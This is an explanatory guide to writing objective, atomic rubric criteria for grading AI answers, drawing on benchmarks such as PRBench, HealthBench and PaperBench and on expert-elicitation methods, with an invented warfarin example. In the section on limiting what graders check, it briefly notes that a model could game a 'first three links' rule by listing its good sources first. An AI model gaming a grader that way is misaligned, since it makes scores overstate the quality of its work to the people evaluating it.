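# Writing rubric criteria that are objective, atomic and checkable by non-experts

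## What a rubric criterion is and who uses it

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to a task. Each criterion is a single statement about the answer, such as "The response advises the patient to see a doctor", and a grader marks it as met or not met. AI developers and researchers use rubrics for open-ended questions in fields like medicine and law, where a chatbot replies with several paragraphs of advice. A specialist in the field normally writes the criteria. The grader can be another specialist or a layperson, but recent benchmarks usually use a language model.

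A program can mark an arithmetic exam against an answer key, but professional advice has no such key. Two good replies to the same patient may share hardly a sentence, and a reply can be right on the main point and dangerously wrong on a detail. One way around this is to show people two answers and ask which they prefer. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) object that the resulting scores are often noisy and subjective, lack expert grounding, and give little guidance on what a model does badly.

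There are too few specialists to read every answer, and the reading is slow. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can reproduce published machine-learning research, and found that a human expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt. Graders would have to repeat this work for every model a benchmark compares, including new ones as they come out.

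A rubric lets a specialist put their knowledge into criteria once, so that a cheaper grader can apply them as often as necessary. For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. The legal contributors all had a law degree (a JD or its equivalent abroad), and those in finance had a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years' experience. Akyürek and colleagues then used a language model as the grader, or "judge", to check answers from 20 models against the criteria three times, producing more than a million verdicts. This arrangement depends on the grader needing less knowledge than the specialist, so each criterion must include any knowledge the grader needs but lacks.

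### Weights and the score

Most rubrics give each criterion a weight. In PRBench the weight is a whole number from −10 to 10, excluding 0. A positive weight marks something a good answer should contain, and a negative weight marks a fault. To make the weights less erratic, the experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. Negative criteria are easy to misread at first, because a grader marks them as met when the fault is present, so a "yes" lowers the answer's score.

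The score for one answer is

score = (sum of the weights of all met criteria, negative ones included) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

An answer that has every desired quality and none of the faults therefore scores 1, however many negative criteria the rubric contains.

An invented example will show the arithmetic. A patient who takes warfarin, a prescription drug that helps prevent blood clots, asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen for back pain. The NHS, in *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, advises patients in Britain to take neither ibuprofen nor aspirin with warfarin unless a doctor has said it is OK, because both increase the chance of bleeding. Paracetamol is safe, at the lowest dose that controls the pain. The danger is well documented. *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025)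 followed 51,794 Danish patients who had started anticoagulants, the class of drugs to which warfarin belongs, after a clot in a vein. They had 3.5 bleeding episodes per 100 person-years while not using painkillers of ibuprofen's type, and 6.3 while using them. (The cohort covers oral anticoagulants as a group, so the figures are not specific to warfarin.)

A pharmacist might turn this into four criteria. The weights are invented too.

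| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The response tells the patient not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it. | +10 |
| The response states that taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of bleeding. | +6 |
| The response names paracetamol as a painkiller that people on warfarin can take. | +4 |
| The response recommends aspirin for the back pain. | −8 |

The positive weights add up to 20. A reply that warns against ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk and suggests paracetamol scores 20/20, or 1. Another reply gives the same warning and reason but suggests aspirin, so it scores (10 + 6 − 8)/20 = 0.40. Without the negative criterion it would have scored 0.80, even though its advice could put the patient in hospital. A reply consisting only of "take aspirin" scores −8/20, or −0.40. PRBench allows negative scores for single answers and includes them in a model's overall average,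 but reports that average as zero if it falls below zero.

Benchmarks use different versions of this formula, so scores from two benchmarks are hard to compare unless both use the same one. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests AI agents that write research reports, divides the weight of the passed criteria by the total weight of all criteria, with no penalties. PaperBench arranges its criteria in a tree. The judge passes or fails each criterion at the lowest level, and each criterion above that gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Akyürek and colleagues also use a second formula to compare categories of criteria, because for some tasks a category contains only negative criteria. They subtract the lowest possible total from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The reply that recommends aspirin after a correct warning then scores (8 + 8)/(20 + 8), or about 0.57, instead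 of 0.40, and even an empty reply gets 0.29.

### What PRBench requires of a criterion

Akyürek and colleagues set their experts five requirements, and backed them up with expert reviewers and an automated check:

- Correct (their word is "constructive"). A criterion must contain no errors or misconceptions. Otherwise a grader who follows it faithfully will reward a mistake, and a lay grader has no means of noticing.
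- Non-overlapping and complete as a set. Overlap punishes an answer twice for one slip. Gaps let an answer reach full marks with something important missing.
- Atomic. Each criterion tests exactly one thing, which prevents the half-met criterion that one grader passes and the next one fails.
- Objective. The criterion is true or false of the answer, and most readers should agree which. This keeps the score from depending on who did the grading.
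- Self-contained. All the information needed for the verdict is in the criterion, so that a gap in the grader's knowledge does not turn into a wrong verdict.

The warfarin rubric does well on most of these. Someone with no medical training can check whether a reply names paracetamol, whereas "names a suitable painkiller" would require them to find out which painkillers are suitable. The rubric fails on completeness. The NHS also warns that taking more than four 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours for longer than a few days may make the blood clot more slowly, and the NHS's *Warfarin* lists symptoms of serious bleeding, such as blood in the urine and unexplained bruising, that call for urgent advice. A reply could omit all of this and still score 1.

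PRBench does not always meet its own standard either. In a sample rubric on bank liquidity, one criterion worth +10 requires the response to state all four listed steps, which on a strict reading are four separate requirements.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

A rubric score is useful only if it is reliable and valid. It is reliable if repeated or independent grading gives the same result, and valid if the criteria measure the quality they are meant to measure. A rubric can be reliable without being valid. For example, graders would agree almost perfectly on "The response is longer than 100 words", but that criterion doesn't measure whether the advice is safe.

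*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes a study that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates. Some dimensions of the rubric tracked conversion closely and others had almost no relation to it, which checking agreement between graders would not have revealed. For PRBench, specialists who had not written the task reviewed each criterion and accepted 93.9% as accurate, relevant and well constructed. That is good evidence for the individual criteria but weaker evidence for the total score, since a set of sound criteria can still have the wrong weights or leave something out.

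Reliability is easier to put a number on. The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree, written p_o for "observed". Its weakness is that graders who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says "yes". Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

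Suppose two graders each give 100 verdicts. Both say yes on 60, both say no on 20, and they disagree on the other 20, with each grader saying yes on 10 of those. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each grader has said yes 70 times and no 30 times, so the probability that both say yes by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability that both say no is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement (p_e) is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa more intuitive in terms of disagreement. These graders disagreed on 20% of verdicts, compared with the 42% expected by chance, a reduction of roughly half.

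Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every answer passes. Suppose two graders both say yes on 80 of 100 verdicts and disagree on the other 20, with each saying yes on 10 of those. They agree 80% of the time. But because each says yes 90 times, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

A widely used scale from Landis and Koch labels kappa values of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* applies the scale to readings of shoulder fractures but describes its categories as arbitrary. Agreement between experts is a more useful point of comparison. On PRBench, pairs of experts averaged a kappa of 0.59.

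Benchmark papers often also report macro F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well one set of verdicts matches another, class by class. For the yes class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the grader's yeses that are also yeses in the reference set) and recall (the share of the reference yeses that the grader found). With two graders, F1 for a class equals twice the number of verdicts they share in that class, divided by the total number of verdicts they gave in it. In the first example above, F1 is 120/140 = 0.86 for yes and 40/60 = 0.67 for no. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.76. Because both classes count equally, a judge cannot get a high macro F1 by passing everything. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024), the chance baseline can be as high as one divided by the number of classes, so with two classes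 a macro F1 of 0.5 may reflect only guessing.

### From the classroom to AI benchmarks

The rubric comes from education, where teachers use it to mark essays and presentations. A holistic rubric gives one grade for the whole piece, while an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each criterion. Stanford's *Rubric Design*, a guide for university writing teachers, presents the choice largely as a tradeoff between validity and reliability. Holistic scoring may be more valid, because the reader's whole reaction counts, but the grade depends more on who the reader is. Analytic scoring is more reliable and makes raters easier to train. But it takes longer to prepare, raters may judge the piece as a whole anyway, and many readers doubt that the traits of a text can be separated. That last doubt also applies to AI answers, where one bad recommendation can undo several good ones.

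Educators usually expect a rubric to describe several levels of quality for each criterion, and would call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist. AI researchers often call such a list a rubric too. Chen and colleagues call the yes-or-no kind an atomic rubric, in which the grader decides "whether" a criterion is met and never "how much". These labels are not settled. Their survey classes PRBench as analytic, although its criteria are binary and its rules require each one to be atomic.

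According to the same survey, evaluators of language models relied largely on holistic judgments up to 2023, such as a single score for an entire answer. Large expert-written rubrics followed in 2025. Starace and colleagues developed theirs with the researchers who wrote the 20 papers that the agents had to reproduce. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. PRBench extended the method to law and finance in November 2025.

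Benchmarks from 2026 keep the general design but differ in who drafts the criteria and how fine the scale is. In *Xpertbench* (2026), experts revise criteria drafted by a model, mostly 15 to 40 per task, and weight each from 1 to 10. *ICBCBench* (2026), which covers financial research reports, uses rubrics that divide 100 points among 12 to 16 sub-dimensions instead of giving yes-or-no verdicts. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, supports binary criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories. Some prompts for language models set requirements much like PRBench's. One in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) tells the model to write five to seven criteria for a task, each under 45 words, atomic, self-contained and checkable with a yes or no, with no overlap between them.

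## Drawing criteria out of specialists

Rules such as "atomic" and "self-contained" govern the form of a criterion, but its content has to come from a specialist. Specialists asked to list everything a good answer should contain usually leave things out of their first list, because they take some steps automatically and no longer notice them. A pharmacist who has answered the warfarin question hundreds of times may check how long the pain has lasted without being aware of it, and so never write it down.

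### How much experts leave out

The clearest measurements of what experts leave out come from surgical teaching. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They compared the recordings with a list of 46 steps they had drawn up with help from three other surgeons. On average, the experts omitted 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions, and 3.6 of the 5 decisions.

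In interviews about the same operation, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps when speaking freely, and 31 after the interviewers asked questions. About a third of the steps were still missing, which is a good reason to ask more than one specialist.

These rates come from three experts and one manual procedure, so they can't be carried over to rubric writing. People may well omit less when the task is to give advice in words. But the experts did worst on knowledge and decisions, which make up most of a rubric for professional advice.

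According to *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, clinicians who teach recall only about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies, and may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. A specialist's first list of criteria could therefore include a rule that they don't follow in practice.

### Interviews that recover the missing steps

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide as they work. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists methods such as observing experts, having them think aloud, and interviewing them with probe questions or about critical incidents.

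One of the best-known interviews is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues developed in 1988 while working with fire commanders. The interviewer selects a real, non-routine event and asks how the expert made the decisions in it (Gary Klein, *Critical Decision Method*). *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) lists what the questions are meant to bring out, such as the cues that mattered and how the expert judged whether a case was typical. Unusual events are useful because the expert probably had to think about them. An interviewer might ask the pharmacist about a patient on warfarin whose question about a painkiller turned out to be complicated.

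Full interviews of this kind take time and training. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, produced a shorter version for US Navy course designers. It has four steps:

1. The expert divides the task into three to six parts and says which of them require difficult thinking.
2. The interviewer asks for examples from the expert's own work, and for each one, what the expert noticed, what they did and why a novice would find it hard.
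3. The expert works through a challenging scenario. At each decision, the interviewer asks how the expert reads the situation, what they would do and what mistakes a novice might make.
4. The interviewer sorts the answers from several experts into a table of difficult points, common errors, cues and strategies.

In one of their examples, a fire commander responding to an explosion in a row of offices would search the office areas first, because the victims are most likely to be there. A novice would follow their training and start at the source of the explosion. An expert asked only to list the steps of a search might give the steps taught in training.

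For the third step, rubric writers can use the question itself as the scenario. They also don't need a specialist to do the interviewing. Militello and colleagues report that graduate students using the method consistently drew out knowledge based on experience and turned it into accurate training materials, although the team that evaluated the method had also developed it. There is some evidence that the extra knowledge is useful. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites learning gains of 30–45% from instruction based on cognitive task analysis, compared with traditional task analysis.

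Some of the Navy instructors Militello and colleagues consulted feared that writing expertise down would produce a list of procedures and miss the skill itself. This objection has less force for rubrics than for training, because a grader only has to recognise a good answer, not produce one. It still applies where quality depends on emphasis or proportion, which are hard to capture in separate yes-or-no statements.

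### Four prompts for a rubric writer

Someone writing a rubric for a single question can get much of the benefit from four prompts that approach the specialist's knowledge from different angles. The table shows what a pharmacist might reply about warfarin and ibuprofen. The replies are invented, but their medical content follows the NHS guidance described earlier.

| Prompt | The pharmacist's raw notes |
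|---|---|
| Describe the ideal answer. | Clear no to ibuprofen unless their doctor has OK'd it. Say why: bleeding. Offer paracetamol, lowest dose that works. |
| What would a novice get wrong? | Swaps the ibuprofen for aspirin, which has the same problem. Or says "ask your doctor" and stops, so the patient still has nothing for the pain. |
| Here are a good answer and a bad one. What is the difference? | The bad one knows about the interaction but says "use with caution". Patients will read that as a yes. |
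| What would a well-informed reader expect, even though the patient didn't ask? | What bleeding looks like: blood in the urine, bruises they can't explain. Get advice urgently. And paracetamol has limits too. More than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days can slow clotting. |

The first prompt produces little more than the three positive criteria in the earlier sample rubric, but it is still the natural place to start because it gives the specialist something to correct.

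Asking experts about novices brings out the negative criteria. Experts often find it easier to recall a mistake they have seen than to state the rule it broke, and a chatbot may make the same mistake. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar prompt in its method for assessing operations. Interviewers ask experts for examples of effective and ineffective performance at each step, and for errors the experts have made or seen.

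Comparing two answers is useful when a specialist can tell which is better but not why. Here the comparison showed that the reply has to tell the patient what to do, not just mention the risk. The specialist may, however, seize on an incidental difference, such as length or tone. Using several pairs makes this less likely, especially if some of the bad answers are long and polished.

The last prompt supplied the bleeding symptoms and the paracetamol limit, which the sample rubric lacked. The prompt comes from *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web and write reports. The paper defines "implicit requirements" as points that a well-informed person would expect without asking, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. In its tests of three commercial agents, 45–50% of all failures were on implicit requirements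 or the synthesis of information. Rubrics without criteria for these two things would have missed many of the failures.

A specialist can always answer this prompt with one more thing that would be nice to have. Sharma and colleagues separate mandatory criteria, which have weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, from optional ones with smaller weights. A practical test is to ask the specialist whether an answer would still be acceptable without the item.

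Benchmarks differ widely in the number of criteria per task. ResearchRubrics has 20 to 43 and PRBench has 10 to 30. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, fixes the number at 30 for every case and reports HealthBench's median as 11. A quota makes specialists keep going after the obvious points, but on a simple question it may lead them to pad the list.

The pharmacist's notes still need rewriting as criteria, because a grader can't mark "patients will read that as a yes" as met or not met. The next section covers that step.

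### How three benchmarks wrote their rubrics

PaperBench, PRBench and ResearchRubrics all had several people work on each rubric, but they involved the most knowledgeable person at different stages.

In PaperBench, a specialist reviewed each rubric only after engineers had drafted it. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors of machine-learning papers, and 20 agreed to help. Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each paper. They started from the broadest outcome, that the agent had reproduced the paper's core contributions, and kept dividing it until they estimated that an expert familiar with the paper could check each lowest-level criterion in under 15 minutes. The draft went through several rounds of internal review before one of the paper's authors checked it for correctness and answered the engineers' questions, often over several more rounds.

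Where the paper itself was ambiguous, the engineers recorded the author's clarifications in an addendum, along with any parts of the paper that are out of scope. The AI agent receives this addendum with the paper, so it doesn't have to guess what the author meant. Where necessary, the judge receives a separate addendum with reference information that the agent doesn't see. Using addenda means the criteria are not fully self-contained, but it avoids repeating the same background in hundreds of them.

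An advantage of this order is that the engineers, rather like interviewers, uncover things the paper's author took for granted, because they have to work out what the paper requires. But an author who receives a finished draft may correct it without noticing what it leaves out. Starace and colleagues also acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would have been just as valid.

PRBench had lawyers and finance professionals write questions within their expertise and then write the rubrics for them. The questions came from their own work or were ones that clients commonly ask. For about 30% of tasks, the expert built up the question through a conversation with a chatbot. A second expert reviewed and edited the draft and gave the writer feedback, and an automated check tested whether the criteria were objective, self-contained and easy to grade. The team also reviewed a random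 sample by hand. In the final validation, independent experts had to give a short written reason for accepting or rejecting each criterion.

Akyürek and colleagues also encouraged the experts to state the jurisdiction in the question when it mattered. Whether an employer owes overtime pay, for example, may depend on where the employee works. If the question doesn't say, two lawyers can write conflicting criteria and both be right. The authors report that stating the jurisdiction helps make the rubric less subjective, though they don't measure by how much. The warfarin question could say that the patient lives in Britain, which would make NHS guidance the obvious reference.

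ResearchRubrics used three people for each of its 101 tasks. The first proposed a question and a set of criteria. The second reviewed them and went back and forth with the first until both were satisfied. The third independently reviewed the result and made any final adjustments. Sharma and colleagues did not use a model to draft any of the criteria because they wanted to avoid anchoring bias.

They use "expert" to mean someone with a strong background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who is good at designing and evaluating tasks, not a specialist in the topic of each question. Contributors worked only in areas they were familiar with, but these included historical analysis and creative writing. This kind of expertise may be enough for questions from the general public, where the standard is what an informed reader would expect. It would be a weak basis for the warfarin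 rubric, because an informed reader may not know that paracetamol can affect clotting too.

All three benchmarks relied mainly on a second reader to notice what the first writer had left out. A reader from the same profession can catch errors, but may share the first writer's blind spots. A pharmacist's draft would probably gain from having another pharmacist check the content and a layperson ask why each point matters and what would happen if the patient ignored it.

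### Pooling experts with the Delphi method

A rubric that has to represent a whole profession must combine the opinions of many experts, usually through the Delphi method. The experts rate a list of statements separately, see the group's results and comments, and then rate the statements again. Because they rate separately, a senior or forceful colleague has less influence than in a meeting.

In surgery, experts typically reach agreement after they have been interviewed. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* reviewed training programmes and found seven studies that described how they drew out experts' knowledge. All seven used interviews with more than one expert. To reach agreement, three then used a modified Delphi process, and the other four used discussion or repeated review of documents.

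Campioni-Norman and colleagues give the most detailed procedure, on behalf of a European and an American surgical society. They recommend usually interviewing more than 15 experts, then using the results to write a list of statements that covers every accepted variation of the operation. The experts rate each statement as mandatory, optional or prohibited. A statement is settled when 70% agree on its rating, although organisers can set a different threshold. Rating continues in rounds until every statement is settled or the panel reaches a preset limit, and a steering committee decides any that remain. The procedure is the advice of specialists who met for two days, and it has not yet been tested as a whole.

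The three ratings suit rubrics well because they correspond to large positive, small positive and negative weights. Suppose ten pharmacists rate four statements about replies to the warfarin question. The counts are invented and show votes for mandatory, optional and prohibited, in that order.

| Statement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply tells the patient not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it. | 10 / 0 / 0 | Settled | Large positive weight |
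| The reply recommends aspirin. | 0 / 0 / 10 | Settled | Negative weight |
| The reply warns against taking more than four 500 mg paracetamol tablets a day for longer than a few days. | 5 / 5 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 0 | Large positive weight, after a change to the question |
| The reply explains how warfarin works. | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 6 / 4 | Dropped |

Campioni-Norman and colleagues estimate that a Delphi process takes about three months, and the interviews before it another three to six. That is reasonable for an assessment that a profession will use for years, but too slow to repeat for each of PRBench's 1,100 tasks. In an AI benchmark, a Delphi process makes most sense for criteria that apply to many questions.

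### When specialists disagree

HealthBench has 34 "consensus criteria" of that kind, which apply across many conversations, as well as criteria written for particular ones. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on the consensus criteria. In most cases two physicians had judged the same answer against the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Even when there is consensus on a criterion, physicians evidently may disagree about whether an answer meets it.

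The study's most useful finding is that physician graders disagreed much more over incomplete or ambiguous questions than over medically uncertain ones. Physicians had separately labelled many of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty.

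This effect is small, as the labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Replacing unusually strict or lenient graders would not have helped much either, since differences between individual physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the disagreement was specific to particular combinations of answer and criterion, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain it. Some of it may be inconsistency by individual physicians, which they could not measure because no physician graded the same case twice.

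When specialists disagree, the first thing to check is whether the question left out a fact. In the invented panel, half the pharmacists had imagined a patient with a day of back pain, and the other half had imagined weeks of it. Neither group was wrong about paracetamol. Once the question said that the pain had lasted two weeks, eight of the ten rated the warning as mandatory. Other disputes can be settled by an authority. PaperBench used the paper's author, and NHS guidance can settle whether patients on warfarin may take ibuprofen on their own initiative.

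Sometimes the facts are clear and more than one answer is good. Militello and colleagues note that putting the same scenario to several experts can reveal when more than one action is acceptable. The criterion should then accept any of them. PRBench's sample rubric on bank liquidity does this by requiring at least two of six listed tactics for timing payments. In the warfarin rubric, if one pharmacist would send a patient with lasting pain to a doctor and another would send them to a pharmacist, the criterion can accept either. This works only if the specialists agree that every alternative is sound. If some consider one option dangerous, listing it would reward an answer they would penalise.

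Dropping the criterion makes sense when the disagreement is a matter of taste and little depends on it. Half the invented panel thought an explanation of how warfarin works was a helpful extra, and the rest thought it distracted from the warning, but a patient is safe either way. Dropping every disputed criterion would be a mistake, because the rubric would then cover only what nobody argues about, and its score could look reliable while leaving out the hardest part of the question. When safety is at stake, it is better to refer the dispute to a named person or group, as the surgeons do with their steering committee.

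Agreement doesn't prove that the content is right, either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used language models as graders and reworded the parts of rubrics on which they disagreed. The models then agreed more with one another, but on all three datasets they matched human graders slightly less well than when other parts had been reworded, by margins small enough to be chance. Specialists could likewise settle on wording that they all accept but that no longer expresses what any of them meant.

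Borgohain and Mariathas suggest recording how the physicians voted instead of reducing their verdicts to a single correct one. A benchmark could then distinguish an answer that every specialist would reject from one that a minority would accept.

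## Wording a criterion so that a non-expert can check it

A specialist's notes assume that the reader shares the specialist's knowledge. If a pharmacist writes "patients will read that as a yes", another pharmacist will understand, but a layperson grading the reply needs to know which words would give a patient that impression. To turn the note into a criterion, the writer has to find out what the pharmacist would look for and what they would accept, and include both in the criterion.

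Much of the practical advice on wording criteria comes from companies that pay people to write rubrics. Outlier, a platform whose contributors help train AI models, suggests in *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think* asking whether two graders working independently would reach the same verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) cover much the same ground in more detail in *Chasing the Tail*, which lists eleven tips. They gave the tips to a model as a prompt, but somebody probably wrote them for human contributors first, since according to one of them the right number of criteria varies by "accounts and task types".

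Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide rules for recognising a faulty rubric in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. Three experts wrote critiques of real rubrics, a model grouped these into candidate faults, and the experts revised the list over further rounds, covering 85 rubrics. Of the nine faults in the final list, "subjective language" and "ungrounded verification" most often prevent a non-expert from checking a criterion.

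### Replace evaluative words with observable features

Words like "clear", "appropriate" and "comprehensive" give a specialist's verdict without the reasons for it. The writer needs to identify what in the reply led to the verdict.

- Before: The response gives a clear warning about ibuprofen.
- After: The response tells the patient not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it.

Aich and colleagues classify a criterion as subjective if it depends mainly on evaluative words, nothing defines those words, and the verdict rests mainly on the grader's judgment. The definition can be a checklist, a measurable threshold, examples of what does and doesn't qualify, or an explicit decision rule. An evaluative word is acceptable if the rubric explains it, for instance by stating that a clear explanation defines the term and gives one example.

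The observable feature has to be the one the specialist cared about. Outlier replaces "concise" with "500 words or fewer" and "well-formatted" with "uses bullet points or a numbered list". Anyone can check these, but 490 words is a long answer to a yes-or-no question, and some answers read better without a list. The pharmacist wanted a clear warning to stop the patient from taking the tablets, so the criterion should test for an instruction not to take them.

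Graders agree more on criteria that leave less to interpretation. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) measured agreement on physics exams with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when graders are interchangeable and close to 0 when the score depends on who did the grading. Human graders reached 0.84 to 0.93 on three criteria about clearly defined points, such as whether the student had recognised the relevant concepts of motion, but 0.63 on whether the student had extracted the relevant information from the problem and 0.41 on mathematical procedures. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), model judges agreed with experts 78–84% of the time on whether an answer addressed the requirements, but 50–66% on "clear execution". Both studies compared criteria for different qualities rather than different wordings for the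 same quality, so some of the gap may arise because some qualities are hard to judge however the criterion is worded.

### Put the expected answer in the criterion

The simplest example comes from Zhang and colleagues:

- Before: Mentions the capital city of Canada.
- After: Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa.

A grader who doesn't know the capital could pass "Toronto" under the first version. The first version is not vague, however, and this is the difference between an ungrounded criterion and a subjective one. Aich and colleagues call a criterion ungrounded when graders could check it if they had a reference answer or a procedure, but the rubric provides neither. Any one of three conditions is enough:

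- The task has a definite answer, but the rubric gives no expected answer, acceptable variants, tolerances or decision rules. Their example is "Totals are correct" for a set of 30 invoices.
- The criterion requires a check against the outside world, such as "all facts are true", without limiting what to check, which sources to use, how to settle conflicts between them or how much must be right.
- The criterion depends on a standard of measurement that nobody has specified. "Exactly 20 pages" means little without a font size and margins.

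People who know the answer easily overlook that a criterion leaves out information needed to check it, and so do models. Aich and colleagues had a model remove the reference values, sources or procedures from half the criteria in each of 60 expert-written rubrics. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to pick the fault from a list of eight. It identified the fault in none of the 60, though it was right about 57% of the time across all the rubrics it saw. Perhaps a model that can supply the missing information doesn't notice the gap. A more promising check is to give someone outside the field the criterion and a sample answer, and ask what they would have to look up.

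*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides direct evidence that graders depend on the expected answer. Six model judges graded answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams under three conditions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was essentially the same with the full rubric (0.880) as with the official answer but no criteria (0.888). With neither, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by about 7% of full marks. In that third condition, judges could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves, but they lost most of that ability on questions where they needed the official answer.

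A layperson grading medical advice is usually in the second position. But Lin's study had no human markers, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Exam questions also tend to have an official answer that a marker can use on its own. Nobody has published one for the warfarin question, so the criteria have to contain the information that an official answer would give.

### List acceptable variants and tolerances

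A single expected answer is often too narrow, because a correct reply can use another name, another unit or another valid example.

- Before: The response names a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.
- After: The response names at least one of the winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, who were Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier.

This pair, adapted from Zhang and colleagues, works because the list is complete, so someone who has never heard of the winners can grade it. If the criterion said "such as Pierre Agostini", the grader would need to know who else had won. "One of the following" is safer for a non-expert than "such as", provided the specialist can list every acceptable answer.

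In the warfarin rubric, a criterion about paracetamol should also accept "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug. If the criterion sets a limit of four 500 mg tablets, it should also give the total as 2 g so that the grader doesn't have to work it out. Numerical answers may need a tolerance. In an invented question about a loan, "calculates a monthly repayment of £1,250" would fail a reply that got £1,251 by rounding at an earlier step, so the criterion could instead say "calculates a monthly repayment between £1,245 and £1,255". The specialist should choose the range, because only they know how large an error would matter.

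No list will cover every paraphrase, so writers often add "or equivalent", but the grader must then decide what is equivalent unless the rubric explains it. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which scores students' answers on evaluating online information, gives its model graders a usable test. Synonyms, standard abbreviations and obvious typing errors count if their meaning clearly matches the criterion. Rhetorical questions, negated statements and ideas that the student explicitly rejects do not count. Under this test, "Some people take aspirin instead, but you shouldn't" does not recommend aspirin, although it contains the words "take aspirin".

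The choice of verb also helps. That sentence would meet a criterion beginning "The response mentions aspirin", but not one beginning "The response recommends aspirin".

### Limit what the grader must check

Some requirements can't be checked against a fact stated in the criterion. For example, a benchmark of research reports may need to test whether the cited sources support the text, so the grader has to open those sources.

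- Before: The response's sources support its claims.
- After: Open the first three links in the response. Each page contains the claim for which the response cites it. If a page does not open, mark the criterion as not met.

With the second version, the grader knows how many links to check, what to look for on each page and what to do if a link fails. Two graders should now do the same work, unless a page changes between their visits. However, they will miss an invented source in fourth place, and a model that learned the rule could put its good sources first. Choosing three links at random would prevent this, but every grader would then need the same selection.

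Zhang and colleagues' stricter tips rule out any criterion that requires an outside search. That suits a rubric like the warfarin one, where a specialist can supply every fact in advance. A layperson would have to research pharmacology to check "The medical information is accurate", so the pharmacist can replace it with the particular errors that would matter, such as recommending aspirin. Errors that the pharmacist didn't think of then won't be penalized, which is one reason to try a rubric on sample answers before using it.

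### State what counts as a pass

Even with the right fact in the criterion, graders may disagree over an answer that comes close. It helps to name the near miss.

- Before: The response explains why ibuprofen is risky with warfarin.
- After: The response states that taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of bleeding. "The two drugs can interact" does not count.

The specialist can usually supply the near miss, because it is often what a weaker reply would say. In the previous section, the pharmacist identified "use with caution" as the phrase that made a reply bad, so it belongs in the criterion on ibuprofen as an example of wording that fails.

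A rule for doubtful cases removes some of the remaining disagreement between graders. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* instructs the grader to mark a yes-or-no criterion as not met when in doubt. This default is strict for a positive criterion but lenient for a negative one, where "not met" means no penalty. If a fault could hurt someone, the rubric writer may prefer to have doubtful cases of it marked as met.

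### Make "met" unambiguous in negative criteria

A negative criterion is met when the fault is present. If the writer phrases it as a rule for good behaviour but still gives it a negative weight, responses that follow the rule lose points.

- Before: The response should not recommend aspirin. (−8)
- After: The response recommends aspirin for the back pain. (−8)

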